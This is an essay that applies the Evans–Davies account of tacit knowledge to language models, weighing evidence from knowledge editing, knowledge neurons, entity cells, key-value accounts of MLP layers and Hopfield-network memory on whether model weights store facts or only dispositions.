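The philosophers Gareth Evans and Martin Davies proposed a test for tacit knowledge that examines the pattern of causes inside a system and doesn't require the system to resemble the world. Two speakers may respond to every sentence in the same way, although one relies on a hundred separate inner states and the other on twenty states that work in combination. Evans and Davies thought such a difference could determine which rules a speaker tacitly knows.

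### Quine's challenge

The linguist Noam Chomsky explained people's ability to speak partly by their tacit knowledge of grammatical rules, which they usually can't state. In 1970 the philosopher W. V. Quine asked how we could tell which rules these were, since many sets of rules may fit everything a speaker says. If the speaker could recite one set, we would have some reason to think that it guided their speech. But as Budding explains the worry, we seem to have no such reason when the rules are tacit.

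Evans replied in 1981 with the example of a tiny language. It has ten names and ten predicates, and every sentence combines one name with one predicate, which makes 100 sentences. One of the names refers to John, another to Harry, and the predicates include words for "bald" and "happy". There are at least two ways to state what all the sentences mean:

- The list theory has 100 axioms, one for each sentence. One axiom gives the meaning of "John is bald", another the meaning of "John is happy", and so on.
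- The word theory has ten axioms for the names and ten for the predicates. It also has a rule of combination, on which a sentence is true if and only if the predicate applies to whatever the name refers to.

Every sentence has the same meaning under both theories, so a speaker who understands the language conforms to both. Quine's challenge is to say what could make it true that the speaker tacitly knows one rather than the other.

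### Twenty states or a hundred

Evans held that tacit knowledge of an axiom is a disposition. Wright (1986) details this view in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* Roughly, speakers tacitly know that a name refers to John if they are disposed to combine it correctly with any predicate they understand. For instance, when they hear the name with the word for "bald", they judge that the sentence is true if and only if John is bald.

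On the simplest analysis of dispositions, this doesn't distinguish the list theory from the word theory. Anyone who understands all 100 sentences gives the right response to each, however they manage it, and so has the disposition for every name and every predicate. But Evans meant dispositions in a "full-blooded" sense, in which someone has a disposition only if some underlying state causes the responses. The list theory then requires 100 such states. The word theory requires 20. Two of them help cause the response to any given sentence, and each helps cause the responses to ten sentences. Evans's proposal is therefore about these underlying states, the categorical bases of a speaker's dispositions.

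We could look for evidence of these states in which sentences speakers stop understanding after an injury. If an injury destroys the state for John's name, the speaker should stop understanding all ten sentences about John but still understand the other 90. A speaker with 100 separate states, one for each sentence, could lose the same ten sentences only if ten states failed. If each state independently had a one in ten chance of failing, all ten would fail together once in ten billion cases.

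Learning provides evidence too. Suppose we teach someone the ten sentences about John and the nine other sentences about being bald, which together contain all 20 words. A learner who acquires a state for each word should understand the remaining 81 sentences on first hearing them, whereas a learner who acquires a state for each sentence would have to learn each of the 81 separately.

Evans thought that a satisfactory account of the speaker's brain would decide between the two theories. Wright replied that evidence about learning and loss would itself determine which account of the brain we accepted. Either way, Quine's challenge has an answer in this case, because the two theories agree about what every sentence means but predict different patterns of learning and loss in the speakers who know them.

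### Losing ten sentences for the wrong reason

Davies developed this into the mirror constraint, which requires the structure of a theory to match the causal structure of the speaker's ability. He also described a case in which the pattern of loss is misleading. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), a philosopher's blog post, retells it. A speaker relies on the list theory and keeps the 100 entries in a memory with ten rows and ten columns. The memory cells need two kinds of nutrient to keep their entries. We can suppose that one kind arrives by row, with a row for each name, and the other by column, with a column for each predicate. If the supply to John's row fails, the speaker loses all ten sentences about John, as would happen if a state for the name were lost.

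The nutrient has nothing to do with what the entries mean. If we shuffled the entries, the nutrient would feed them equally well, and if it ran out, it would take ten unrelated sentences with it. Davies concluded that the speaker doesn't tacitly know the word theory, because the causal structure isn't sensitive to the information in the cells.

He therefore also looked at how speakers revise their understanding. Suppose the speaker discovers that the name refers to Jack, not John. If the speaker has a state for each word, a single correction changes the meaning of ten sentences, whereas correcting one entry in the memory grid leaves the other nine unchanged.

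Davies also used revision to distinguish the word theory from a similar theory that builds the rule of combination into each predicate's axiom instead of stating it as a general rule. The similar theory has 20 axioms instead of 21, and the title of Davies's 1987 paper asks whether a 5 per cent difference can matter. It could matter if the speaker discovered, say, that combining a name with a predicate in this language describes how things used to be. With a general rule, one correction would change how the speaker understands all 100 sentences, whereas without it, correcting the axiom for "bald" would change only the ten that contain that word.

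The blog post raises the possibility of an equivalent of the nutrient supply for revision. Such a device is possible but would be harder to build. To carry a correction along John's row, it would have to replace John with Jack in every entry while leaving "bald" and "happy" alone. So it would have to respond to the part that the ten entries share, which the nutrient supply never does. It might respond only to the shape of that part, though, and not to the fact that it refers to someone. According to the post, Wright similarly complained that a match in causal structure might show sensitivity to syntax but not to meaning.

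Wright argued in 1986 that if we found one state underlying a speaker's understanding of all ten sentences about John, we could keep the list theory and add that finding as a fact about the speaker's brain. The evidence would not force us to replace the list with axioms about what names refer to. Ramsey makes much the same complaint about weights. Both he and Wright accept the causal structure and ask what a description in terms of content adds.

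Wright prefers to compare speakers to homing pigeons. We could write a program that would get a pigeon home, then ask whether the bird's nervous system embodies the information in the program, without expecting one inner state for each line. Miller, in *Tacit Knowledge* (1997), argues that this comparison presupposes the mirror constraint instead of replacing it. Wright admits that we urgently need an account of what it is for a system to embody information. Without one, the comparison doesn't help us decide whether a network's weights embody any.

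### Why Davies thought that networks fail

In 1990 Davies asked whether neural networks could have tacit knowledge of rules. Budding finds three conditions for such knowledge in his account. The first, semantic description, requires a system's inputs and outputs to have meanings. The second, causal systematicity, is the main one. It requires that when a group of input-output pairs share a pattern in their meanings, a single mechanism in the system, which Davies calls a causal common factor, helps to produce all of them. The third, syntactic structure in a non-grammatical sense, requires the inputs in such a group to share a physical property that engages the mechanism.

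Dennett's calculator meets all three conditions. Its inputs and outputs stand for numbers. The carry from the middle column is a common factor for 2 + 2, 3 + 2 and 6 + 2, and those sums share a physical property, since both numbers in each sum have a 1 in the middle column in binary. The table calculator has no common factor for carrying. Davies's account thus gives a reason, which Dennett did not, for crediting only the first device with tacit knowledge of how to carry.

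Davies thought that distributed representations in networks lack syntactic structure. The activation pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" may differ from the pattern in "a cup of coffee", so there may be no single pattern that is present whenever the network represents coffee. Without a shared pattern, nothing guarantees that the same mechanism will handle both phrases. Similar patterns may still lead to similar processing, but that makes a network only approximately systematic.

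Andy Clark's *Connectionism, competence, and explanation* (1990) describes a standard connectionist view, due to Smolensky, on which a classical theory of some ability fits an idealised part of a network's behaviour. On this view, even where the theory fits closely, we shouldn't explain the behaviour by saying that the network tacitly knows the theory. Clark contrasts this with a "rogue" model, in which one part or aspect of the system does embody the knowledge.

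In *Concepts, Connectionism, and the Language of Thought*, Davies argues that our ordinary view of ourselves as thinkers supports the hypothesis of a language of thought, and that connectionism conflicts with that hypothesis. If he is right on both points, a good connectionist theory of the mind would cast doubt on our ordinary view of ourselves.

### Budding's case for language models

Budding accepts most of Davies's account but argues that language models can pass his test. Semantic description is the easiest condition to meet, because a model's inputs and outputs are words, which have conventional meanings. A printed phrasebook would also meet it, so meeting it is no evidence of how a model works.

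Budding proposes a weaker condition for syntactic structure, under which inputs with similar meanings need not share an identical property as long as the model gives them nearby vectors. The evidence comes from embedding studies, which have found that distances between vectors reflect, among other things, similarities in word meaning.

But a network doesn't always treat nearby vectors the same way. Suppose "coffee" has the vector (1, 0.2) in one phrase and (0.9, 0.4) in another. A hidden unit with weights of 1 and −2 and a threshold of 0.3 responds to the first phrase, where the dot product is 0.6, but not to the second, where it is 0.1. So the studies of embeddings show that a shared mechanism could pick out inputs with similar meanings, but we need other evidence that one does.

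Budding may also concede more to Davies than necessary. The embedding for "coffee" is the same wherever the word occurs, apart from adjustments for position, so inputs that share a word share an exact property at the start. The weaker condition is needed for inputs that share a meaning but no words, such as "France" and "the country between Spain and Belgium".

The argument for causal systematicity relies on interventions. Budding imagines a network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin". The network might have memorised every sentence separately, or it might have one mechanism for all the sentences about the Eiffel Tower and another for those about the Brandenburg Gate. We could find out which, as with the two calculators, by changing one part of the network and seeing how many answers change.

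Kevin Meng and colleagues reported something like the wider effect in 2022, when they used rank-one editing to change single facts in the weights of the model GPT-J. The new answers usually carried over to paraphrases, and most unrelated answers stayed the same. Budding concludes that the edited MLP layer functions as a kind of causal common factor. But GPT-J is an early model, and Peter Hase and colleagues later found that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well as edits where the fact seemed to be located. Budding suggests that a common factor may extend over several layers.

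An edit also leaves open whether the old answers had a common cause. It adds a new association, which may be a common factor even if the old one was not. Suppose the original model had a separate route from each wording of the question to "Paris", and every route began from the vector at the word "Tower". An edit that wrote "Rome" strongly enough into that vector might override all the routes at once. To show that the old answers had a common cause, we would have to damage some of the original weights and find that the answers failed together. Evans had this kind of evidence in mind when he wrote about loss.

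In the dissertation *What do language models know when they know language?* (2025), Budding returns to interventions and sets out criteria for identifying common factors. The criteria build on James Woodward's theory of causal explanation, in which causes are, roughly, things we could change to change their effects. Budding evaluates two existing methods and finds preliminary evidence that at least one of them identifies tacit knowledge.

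### One fact, or everything about France?

We can arrange facts in a grid, as Evans did with sentences, with a row for each country and a column for each relation, such as capital, currency or official language. Each cell holds one fact triple. A model might have a common factor for a single cell, a whole row or a whole column.

An edit that survives paraphrase is evidence about how a model stores a single fact. If we change France's capital to Lyon, and the model then names Lyon however we word the question, one state probably underlies its answers to many wordings. But if its answers about France's currency and language stay the same, the edit gives us no reason to think that its facts about France share an underlying state. The model resembles the speaker with a state for each word in how it handles wordings, but it could still resemble the speaker with a state for each sentence in how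 it handles facts.

Standard editing tests can't reveal a common factor behind all of a network's answers about one subject, because they count changes to the other answers as errors. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) illustrates a set of such tests with an edit that changes who the musician Prince's sibling is. The new answer should also appear when the question calls him Prince Roger Nelson, while unrelated facts about him should stay the same. An edit that altered a common factor for everything about Prince would fail these tests.

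Editing one fact should sometimes change others. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), which introduced these tests, lists for each relation the others that depend on it in meaning and gives rules for working out the new answers. For example, if Prince has a new sibling, the profession of Prince's sibling may change too. But a model could pass by inferring the right answer from two separately stored facts, so passing wouldn't establish a factor for the row either.

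Looking for unintended effects within a row would be more informative. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) notes that researchers usually edit one relation of a subject and then move on to a different subject, so they may miss disturbances among related facts about the same subject. It proposes editing several relations of one subject together. If these edits disturbed one another more than edits to different subjects did, that would suggest that the facts in a row rely partly on the same mechanism.

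Work on single neurons, the hidden units of an MLP layer, provides more direct evidence. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) searched seven models for neurons that respond consistently to varied prompts about one entity, such as a particular person or place. In Qwen2.5-7B, suppressing one of these "entity cells" stopped the model from recalling facts about that entity but didn't affect its recall of facts about others. For most entities, activating a single cell was enough to make the model recall correct facts, even when the prompt didn't mention the entity. The causal evidence was clearest in this model and varied between model families.

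This is close to the loss Evans described for a name. The experiments changed activations, but they are also evidence about weights, because holding a neuron at zero for every input has the same effect as setting all its outgoing weights to zero.

There is also evidence about columns. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for neurons tied to a relation regardless of subject, and tested them by comparing a model's performance with and without them, both on that relation and on others. It found such neurons, and they also generalised across languages, though some seemed to interfere when the model processed other relations. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work that separated information about the relation from information about the subject and transplanted the relation information into other prompts. If a model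 can combine the same relation with a new subject in this way, it has something like the word theory's division between names and predicates.

But the fact that Paris is the capital of France doesn't follow from what "France" and "capital" mean, whereas the meaning of "John is bald" does follow from the meanings of its words and the rule for combining them. Even a model with a perfect common factor for France and another for capitals would need something that links this pair to Paris. So we should expect a model that has factors for rows and columns to have something specific to each cell too, unless a row's factor contains all the separate facts about its country.

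Davies's nutrient example suggests caution about what entity cells contain. If a model loses every fact about France when it loses one cell, that doesn't show that the cell contained those facts, just as the loss of John's row didn't show that the nutrient contained the meaning of his name. But the activation experiments show that an entity cell does more than supply a nutrient, because feeding a row wouldn't make the speaker start talking about John. The cell seems to select which entity the model recalls facts about, and it could work like a name or an address, with the facts themselves in other weights.

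### What a common factor leaves open

Evans's two speakers have the same 100 dispositions to respond to sentences, but they differ in what they can learn, lose and revise together. The claim that a network has "only dispositions" therefore covers several hypotheses. A model that answers questions about France might have a separate mechanism for every wording, one for every fact, or mechanisms for subjects and relations that it combines. Someone who says that weights hold only dispositions needs to specify which, because damage and retraining would have different effects in each case.

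Davies's conditions also exclude Ramsey's rock. A slope and a roll have no meanings, so nothing in the rock could be a common factor for a pattern in meanings. If a network meets the conditions, critics can no longer accuse a defender of counting every structure that grounds a disposition as tacit knowledge.

Still, a critic could accept all the experimental findings on neurons and conclude only that the weights ground *structured* dispositions. Cummins would say that even the adding circuit, with its common factor, only executes the rule for carrying. Budding, following Davies, does not require the common factors to have a semantic description. A model could then have tacit knowledge in this sense even if no part of its weights had the content that Paris is the capital of France. Leaving out this requirement makes the account easier to test, but meeting the account's conditions is not enough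 to show that the weights represent the fact.

This would not have troubled Evans. He held that tacit knowledge of a language is a different kind of state from ordinary belief, because people use it only to speak and understand and can't combine it with their other beliefs to reach new conclusions. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* goes further and concludes that it isn't knowledge, since it has no connection to the speaker's reasons or concepts. Budding leaves aside whether "knowledge" is the right word.

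We expect people who know France's capital to use that fact for much more than answering one question, which makes it different from a rule of grammar. A common factor might produce a model's answers to every wording of "What is the capital of France?" but play no part in other tasks, for which the model might store the same fact separately.

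## How do language models store facts in their MLP layers?

If one inner state underlies a model's answers about France's capital, many interpretability researchers would look for it in the MLP layers. They describe each of these layers as a memory of keys and values, an account that Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, worked out in detail. Leaving out some constant terms, they write what the layer adds to a token's vector x as

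MLP(x) = Σ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

Here kᵢ is a row of the first weight matrix, vᵢ is the matching row of the second, f is the nonlinear function, and Σ sums over all the hidden units.

1. The layer takes the dot product of x with every key, which gives each key a match score.
2. The nonlinear step turns the scores into strengths, typically by reducing low scores to zero or nearly zero.
3. The layer multiplies each value by its strength, adds up the results, and adds the total to the token's running state.

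A neuron's incoming weights are its key, and its outgoing weights are its value. Many newer models, such as those in the LLaMA family, have three matrices in each MLP layer. Hong and colleagues treat the first two together as the keys.

Suppose a token's vector has three numbers, which are high when the text concerns France, capitals and currencies respectively. One neuron has the key (1, 1, 0) and a value that makes "Paris" more probable. Another has the key (1, 0, 1) and a value that makes "euro" more probable. The nonlinear step subtracts 1 from each score and sets anything negative to zero. For "The capital of France is", the vector is (1, 1, 0), the scores are 2 and 1, and the strengths are 1 and 0, so the layer adds the value for "Paris" and nothing for "euro". Without the nonlinear step, the layer would be a linear associator that adds the two neurons' grids together, and it would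 mix some of the value for "euro" into its answer because the keys overlap.

In real layers, a single key can match several patterns. Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons in each MLP layer. They picked 160 keys at random, found the 25 training passages that best matched each key, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. In the lower layers, the passages often ended with the same word, such as "substitutes", while in the upper layers they more often shared a topic, such as television shows.

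The values were harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues compared the word each value scored highest with the next word in the passage that best matched its key. In the first ten layers, the two almost never agreed. In the upper layers, they agreed up to 3.5 per cent of the time, compared with 0.0004 per cent expected by chance. A typical input also activated between 10 and 50 per cent of a layer's neurons, and in at least 68 per cent of cases, the word the whole layer scored highest was not the top word for any single value. So even if an MLP layer is a memory, it need not store each fact in a single key-value pair.

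### Neurons for single facts

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, proposed that a few neurons express each fact. They tested BERT, an early language model that fills in blanks, on 27,738 facts, such as that Dublin is the capital of Ireland. To measure a neuron's contribution to an answer, they raised its activation in 20 steps from zero to its normal value and estimated how much the right answer's probability changed. They kept the neurons that scored highly across many wordings of the same fact and called them knowledge neurons.

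Dai et al. found an average of 4.13 knowledge neurons per fact in BERT. They had adjusted the selection threshold for each relation until the average fell between two and five, so the low number doesn't show that BERT stores facts compactly. Their interventions are better evidence. Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero reduced the probability of the right answer by 29 per cent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31 per cent. Facts with different relations shared almost no knowledge neurons. The neurons for the fact that Dublin is Ireland's capital were also much more active for a sentence stating that fact than for one calling Dublin an iconic destination in Ireland.

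In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same method to grammar. They looked for neurons that help BERT choose between "this" or "that" and "these" or "those", and found one for the singular words and one for the plural words. Suppressing the plural neuron made plural words less probable, including words not used in the search, such as "several". But it also reduced the probability of "scattered", which isn't a plural word but occurs more often with plural nouns. Niu and colleagues concluded that MLP layers store "token expression patterns", not knowledge.

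The comparison with grammar doesn't support this conclusion by itself, because the same layers could store both grammar and facts, and one search method may find both. The comparison does show that finding a few influential neurons is not enough to establish that they hold a fact. The case of "scattered" is stronger evidence, because a neuron that represented plural number should not treat a word as plural just because of the words it appears with.

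Niu and colleagues also found that suppressing the neurons overturned at most 5.2 per cent of BERT's grammatical choices. For facts, they cite tests on other models in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended answer in 2 to 48 per cent of cases, depending on the model and data. These neurons evidently don't control the answers alone. But a fact might have several vehicles, like copies of a document, in which case removing one would often leave the answer unchanged.

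A more recent replication casts doubt on the method. *Darkness Visible* (2026) applied it to 20 prompts in a different kind of language model, with answers as varied as "Paris", "Jupiter" and "Au". If the neurons it identified stored the facts, they should have differed between prompts, but eight of them appeared for at least 16 of the 20 prompts. Setting the top 20 neurons for each prompt to zero raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 8 percentage points. According to *Darkness Visible*, these neurons push the model towards common function words, and the method finds neurons that influence an answer rather than neurons that store it.

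This means we can't assume that the same method finds stored facts in models other than BERT. It doesn't refute the results for BERT, where suppression had the opposite effect and different relations had different neurons.

### Neurons for people and places

The "entity cells" in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* answer part of Niu and colleagues' objection. In Qwen2.5-7B, most misspellings and variants of Barack Obama's name led to the same cell, and results were similar for the acronym FBI and for the name of Paris in several languages. A neuron that tracked only a particular string of letters would not do this. For 99 per cent of the 200 people and places tested, the best candidate cell was in the first six of the model's 28 layers.

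To test whether a cell matters, the researchers multiplied its activation by a negative number, which reverses the cell's effect on the running state rather than just switching it off. At a setting of −3, the model's score for recalling facts about Obama fell from 1 to 0.123, while its score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 cells, 131 passed this kind of test. The effect is highly selective, but it doesn't show that the model would forget Obama if the cell were only switched off.

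The researchers also took 109 questions that the model could answer when it saw the name, and replaced the name with "X". They then activated a cell and checked whether a correct answer was among the model's five most probable next tokens. It was in 63.3 per cent of cases when they activated the right cell, compared with 1.8 per cent when they activated a cell for someone else. They chose the strength of the activation separately for each entity, which may have improved the result, but the difference is still too large to dismiss.

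To study specialisation on a larger scale, Hong and colleagues wrote ten multiple-choice questions about each of 525 Wikipedia subjects and tested 20 models. For each subject, they found the value vectors whose strengths differed most between questions about it and questions about other subjects. They removed between 10 and 50 per cent of the value vectors in every layer after the first five, and compared the drop in performance on that subject with the drop on others. The damage was more selective in models that had scored higher on the questions, with a correlation of 0.92.

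Part of that correlation may come from the test. If each question has four options, a model that scores 30 per cent can lose only 5 points before it reaches chance, while one that scores 80 per cent can lose 55. A higher-scoring model can therefore show more selective damage even if its storage is no more specialised. Hong and colleagues found a similar pattern when models wrote out their answers, where guessing helps much less. They also trained two models further on new knowledge and found that keeping similar knowledge in the same value vectors improved performance. Specialisation is therefore probably real, but removing a tenth or more of a layer's values is a very coarse way to look for a fact.

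### How facts get into the weights

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, tracked how small transformers learn facts from the start of training. They trained the models, the main one with 8 layers and 44 million parameters, on biographies of invented people. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer, and none could be inferred from the others. They tested each person's attributes with sentence templates that had not appeared with that person in training, so a model could not succeed by reciting a sentence it had seen.

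The models learned in three phases. They quickly learned which attributes were common overall, such as frequent birthplaces. Their performance then plateaued for a long time at the best level possible without information about specific individuals. Finally, they began to connect people with their own attributes. The length of the plateau was almost proportional to the number of people.

Zucchet and colleagues attribute the delay to the attention layers. Until attention brings information from a person's name to the position where the model must predict the attribute, errors do little to correct the weights that should respond to the name. To test this, they trained a new model using the attention patterns of a model that had already passed the flat period, and the new model had no flat period. So what an MLP layer can learn about a person depends on the information it receives from the attention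 layers.

As the models learned about the people in their training data, they also began making confident predictions about people they had never seen. When Zucchet and colleagues then trained them on new people, the associations already stored in the MLP layers quickly deteriorated. We should expect something like this if many facts share the same weights.

Zucchet and colleagues define knowledge as information that a model has stored independently of the form it took in the training data. By this definition, a broad enough disposition, such as being able to correctly complete any sentence about a person's birthplace, would count as knowledge.

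### What a count of bits measures

Researchers also study storage by measuring how many facts a network of a given size can hold. They often express this capacity in bits per parameter. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options, so it takes 10 bits to pick one value out of 1,024. If each of 1,000 keys is randomly assigned one of those 1,024 values, a network that gives the right value for every key has stored 10,000 bits. If it needed 5,000 parameters to do so, its capacity would be 2 bits per parameter.

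Garcia and colleagues prove that if each weight can hold only a fixed number of bits, the number of weights any design needs to store facts must grow at least in proportion to the number of keys multiplied by the logarithm of the number of values. They also show how to calculate an MLP layer's weights directly, without training, so that the number of facts it can store grows with the number of weights as fast as this limit allows. According to them, the number of facts language models store grows at this rate too.

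Storage capacity is evidence against the simplest version of the knowledge-neuron idea, in which each neuron holds one fact. In the model that Geva and colleagues studied, each neuron has 1,024 weights in its key and 1,024 in its value, so a fact worth 10 bits would take up 2,048 weights. Garcia and colleagues note that capacity would grow too slowly if facts were stored in individual neurons. Facts probably share neurons, as they do in superpositional storage.

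A count of bits measures how much behaviour the weights can fix. It can rule out wasteful arrangements, but otherwise we can infer very little from it about the form in which they do so. A network with 10,000 bits about capitals might have 1,000 stored contents or 1,000 separate dispositions to answer. Random facts are useful for measuring capacity because a network can't save space by finding a pattern in them. For the same reason, success with them is little evidence of whether a model would store related facts in a way that reflects their relations.

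Garcia and colleagues also found that a layer could store every fact by their definition and still be of little use inside a transformer. Attention delivered slightly inaccurate keys, and the layer then often selected the wrong value unless the right one had scored clearly higher than the others with the exact key. Whether a layer can supply a fact therefore depends partly on the accuracy of the keys it receives.

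### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition is an attempt to find the natural parts of a network's weights, rather than starting with its neurons. Attribution-based parameter decomposition, the earliest of these methods, divides all the weights into components that add up to the original network, and trains the components so that only a few are needed for any one input. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced the computation needed by using simpler components. Each one is a grid of the products of two vectors' entries, like the grid that stored the France pair in the linear associator. It responds to one direction in its input and writes one direction in its output.

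The memory for France and Japan shows why these methods might help. Its four weights could equally have come from storing two different pairs, with the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1). But suppose the memory only ever receives the keys for France and Japan. If we split its weights into a France grid and a Japan grid, each input needs only one grid, and we can remove the other without changing the answer. If we split them into grids for (1, 0) and (0, 1), every input needs both. So if we choose the split that uses the fewest grids per input, we get France and Japan, even though the weights alone don't favour either split.

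Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a stricter version of the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. This version requires that any combination of the pieces an input doesn't need can be removed, wholly or partly, and training searches for the combinations whose removal would do the most damage. This prevents the method from creating a separate piece for every input. The researchers found about 10,000 pieces in use, of which the model needed an average of 205 at each token.

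Many of the pieces had recognisable roles. One was active at the start of emoticons, and Bushnaq and colleagues changed the direction it wrote so that the model completed emoticons as surprised faces. They chose a task that suited the method, however, and a conventional correction trained on 947 examples caused fewer side effects than their edit. The division of the weights was also imperfect. With only the pieces marked as necessary, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12 per cent of its training, and a longer search for damaging combinations found some that changed its output drastically.

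The announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* described its approach as more or less ready for models that people care about. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) found otherwise. Cao and colleagues gave an AI judge four passages that activated one piece of a weight matrix and one that activated another, and asked it to pick the odd one out. With the pieces that the earlier approach found in one MLP matrix of Gemma-2-2B, the judge did no better than the 20 per cent expected from guessing. Their own method, which ties each piece to a pattern in the model's activations and checks it against the matrix's output, scored 62 per cent on the same matrix and 57 per cent on an attention matrix in the larger Qwen-3-8B. But the example of stored meaning that they traced through an MLP layer, in the small model GPT-2, was an association between topics rather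 than a fact: it led from news organisations such as NBC and Fox to news in general.

In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) made the closest attempt to isolate single facts. They decomposed GPT-2 using only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and one about Tiger Woods playing golf. In the first MLP layer, they found two pieces that were active only for Bryant's name and one that was active only for Woods's. Suppressing the corresponding directions in the original model made the right sport much less probable and had little effect on other examples.

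However, when only two sentences are compared, a piece unique to one of them might concern Woods in general. To show that it carried the fact about golf, we would need to suppress it and find that the model could still answer other questions about Woods, such as where he was born. The model also still named Tiger Woods when asked for the most famous athlete in golf, so at most the piece lets it recall the sport when given the athlete. None of these methods has yet convincingly isolated a single fact in a real language model.

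### Do "key" and "value" name representations?

The formula holds for any MLP layer of the right design, including one whose weights are still random, even though the words "key" and "value" suggest a database. Papers also use these words differently. Geva and colleagues use "keys" for rows of weights, whereas *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses it for the activations those weights produce. Garcia and colleagues count any assignment of values to keys as a set of facts, whether or not it matches anything in the world. In all three cases, the words describe a mapping from inputs to outputs, and we need a further reason to say that the weights represent France.

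*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) claims that a weight can encode a factual connection. This is a natural way to describe the three-number example. Suppose one pattern of activation stands for France and capitals, and another stands for Paris. Neither pattern contains the fact that Paris is the capital of France. The neuron's weights connect the two patterns, and if the weights led to Lyon instead, the model would have the capital wrong.

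Cummins would say that the neuron only executes an instruction to produce "Paris" when the input concerns France and capitals. The key-value formula fits this description, because it specifies what the layer returns for each input but not whether the model can use the connection in any other way.

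## Is a recalled fact retrieved or rebuilt?

Describing an MLP layer as a key-value memory suggests that a language model retrieves facts, meaning that each fact is stored before anyone asks for it and recall copies it out. A system that reconstructs a fact instead produces it anew from the cue and from traces left by many earlier inputs. If a model rebuilds "Paris" every time someone asks for the capital of France, a critic might conclude that the weights never held that content and only disposed the model to produce it.

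### Three dinners in eight units

Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, rejected the idea that memory works like a filing cabinet. In the networks they describe, a memory is a pattern of activity across a group of units, and all the memories use the same units. Storing a pattern means changing the weights to make it stable, so that the units stop changing once they reach it. When the network is given part of a pattern as a cue, the units act on one another until they have filled in the rest. Hinton and colleagues say that "patterns which are not active do not exist anywhere", and the network re-creates them at each recall.

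A Hopfield network, named after the physicist John Hopfield, works like this. Suppose that one has to store three dinners at Anna's house:

| | Anna's house | Wine | Cake | Candles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First dinner | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Second dinner | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Third dinner | yes | yes | yes | no |

Each feature has two units, which take the value 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". The weight between two units is the number of dinners in which their values matched, minus the number in which they differed. This gives three possible weights:

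- 3 between the two units for the same feature, which always matched
- 1 between a unit for Anna's house and a unit for anything else, which matched in two dinners and differed in one
- −1 between units for two different items out of wine, cake and candles, which matched in one dinner and differed in two

To update, each unit multiplies every other unit's value by the weight between them and adds up the products. It becomes 1 if the total is positive and −1 if the total is negative. All the units update at the same time.

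Now we damage the first dinner by setting the four units for cake and candles to 0. Each cake unit gets 1 + 1 from the units for Anna's house and (−1 × −1) + (−1 × −1) from the wine units. The total is 4, so the cake units switch to 1. The candle units also switch to 1, and the units for Anna's house and wine keep their values. The network has restored the first dinner, and further updates change nothing.

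Suppose instead that the cue is Anna's house alone, with the other six units at 0. Each of the six gets 1 + 1 = 2 and switches to 1. The result is a dinner with wine, cake and candles, which never took place. This pattern is also stable. A wine unit now gets 3 from its partner, 2 from the units for Anna's house, −2 from the cake units and −2 from the candle units, for a total of 1, so it stays on.

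Hinton and colleagues call a pattern like this a confabulation, because it is stable only as a result of storing several other patterns. They see no sharp line between confabulation and genuine memory, and say the subject may be unable to tell the two apart. False memories are sometimes less stable than real ones, but not always. In the imaginary dinner, the wine units have a total of only 1, whereas every unit in a real dinner has a total of 5 in the right direction. But the exact reverse of the first dinner (somewhere other than Anna's, with wine, no cake and no candles) is just as stable as the first dinner, even though the network never stored it.

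Someone who knows what the network learned can trace its output back to particular dinners. Each weight is a sum of contributions from the three dinners, so we can split any unit's total in the same way. When the cue is Anna's house without wine, the first dinner contributes all 4 of the cake unit's total and the other two contribute 0. If there had been no cake at the first dinner, the network would have filled in "no cake". When the cue is Anna's house alone, the three dinners contribute 2, −2 and 2, so the network in effect takes a majority vote. Both outputs are reconstructions from shared weights, but only the first gets its details from one particular dinner.

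### Does remembering need a trace with content?

Philosophers of memory have a similar dispute about people. C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher proposed the causal theory of memory in 1966. On this theory, someone who remembers an event must have experienced it and must represent it now, and the experience must have caused the present representation in the right way (Michaelian and Robins, 2018). Martin and Deutscher imagined a painter who believes he is inventing a farmyard but paints, in detail, one he saw as a child. They thought he was remembering it, because a trace of the experience explains the details of the picture. They required the trace to be a structural analogue of the experience, so that it preserves the experience's content over time.

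Robins argues in *Representing the past* that we can't track the causal history of a single memory if traces are distributed. When many experiences alter the same connections, we can't say which part of the network came from which experience. She concludes that philosophers must choose between the causal theory and distributed traces. Sutton and O'Brien argue in *Distributed traces and the causal theory of constructive memory* that we can keep both, because a trace can be distributed and still have content.

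The dinner network gives some support to Sutton and O'Brien. All three dinners share its weights, yet we could trace the cake to the first dinner, though only with a separate record of the dinners. Robins could fairly reply that the history is in that record and not in the weights.

Her objection matters less for facts than for events. Remembering a particular dinner requires a link to that dinner, but most people who know the capital of France couldn't say when they learned it, and their knowledge need not come from any one occasion. For a language model, the corresponding requirement would be that training on texts about France's capital left something in the weights that now determines the answer, no matter how many texts contributed.

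Kourken Michaelian denies that remembering requires a memory trace. On his simulation theory, to remember an event is to imagine it using a system that reliably produces accurate representations of one's past, and no content has to come from the original experience. If the same is true of facts, a model could remember the capital of France without any stored content, and its reliability would not be evidence that its weights represent anything.

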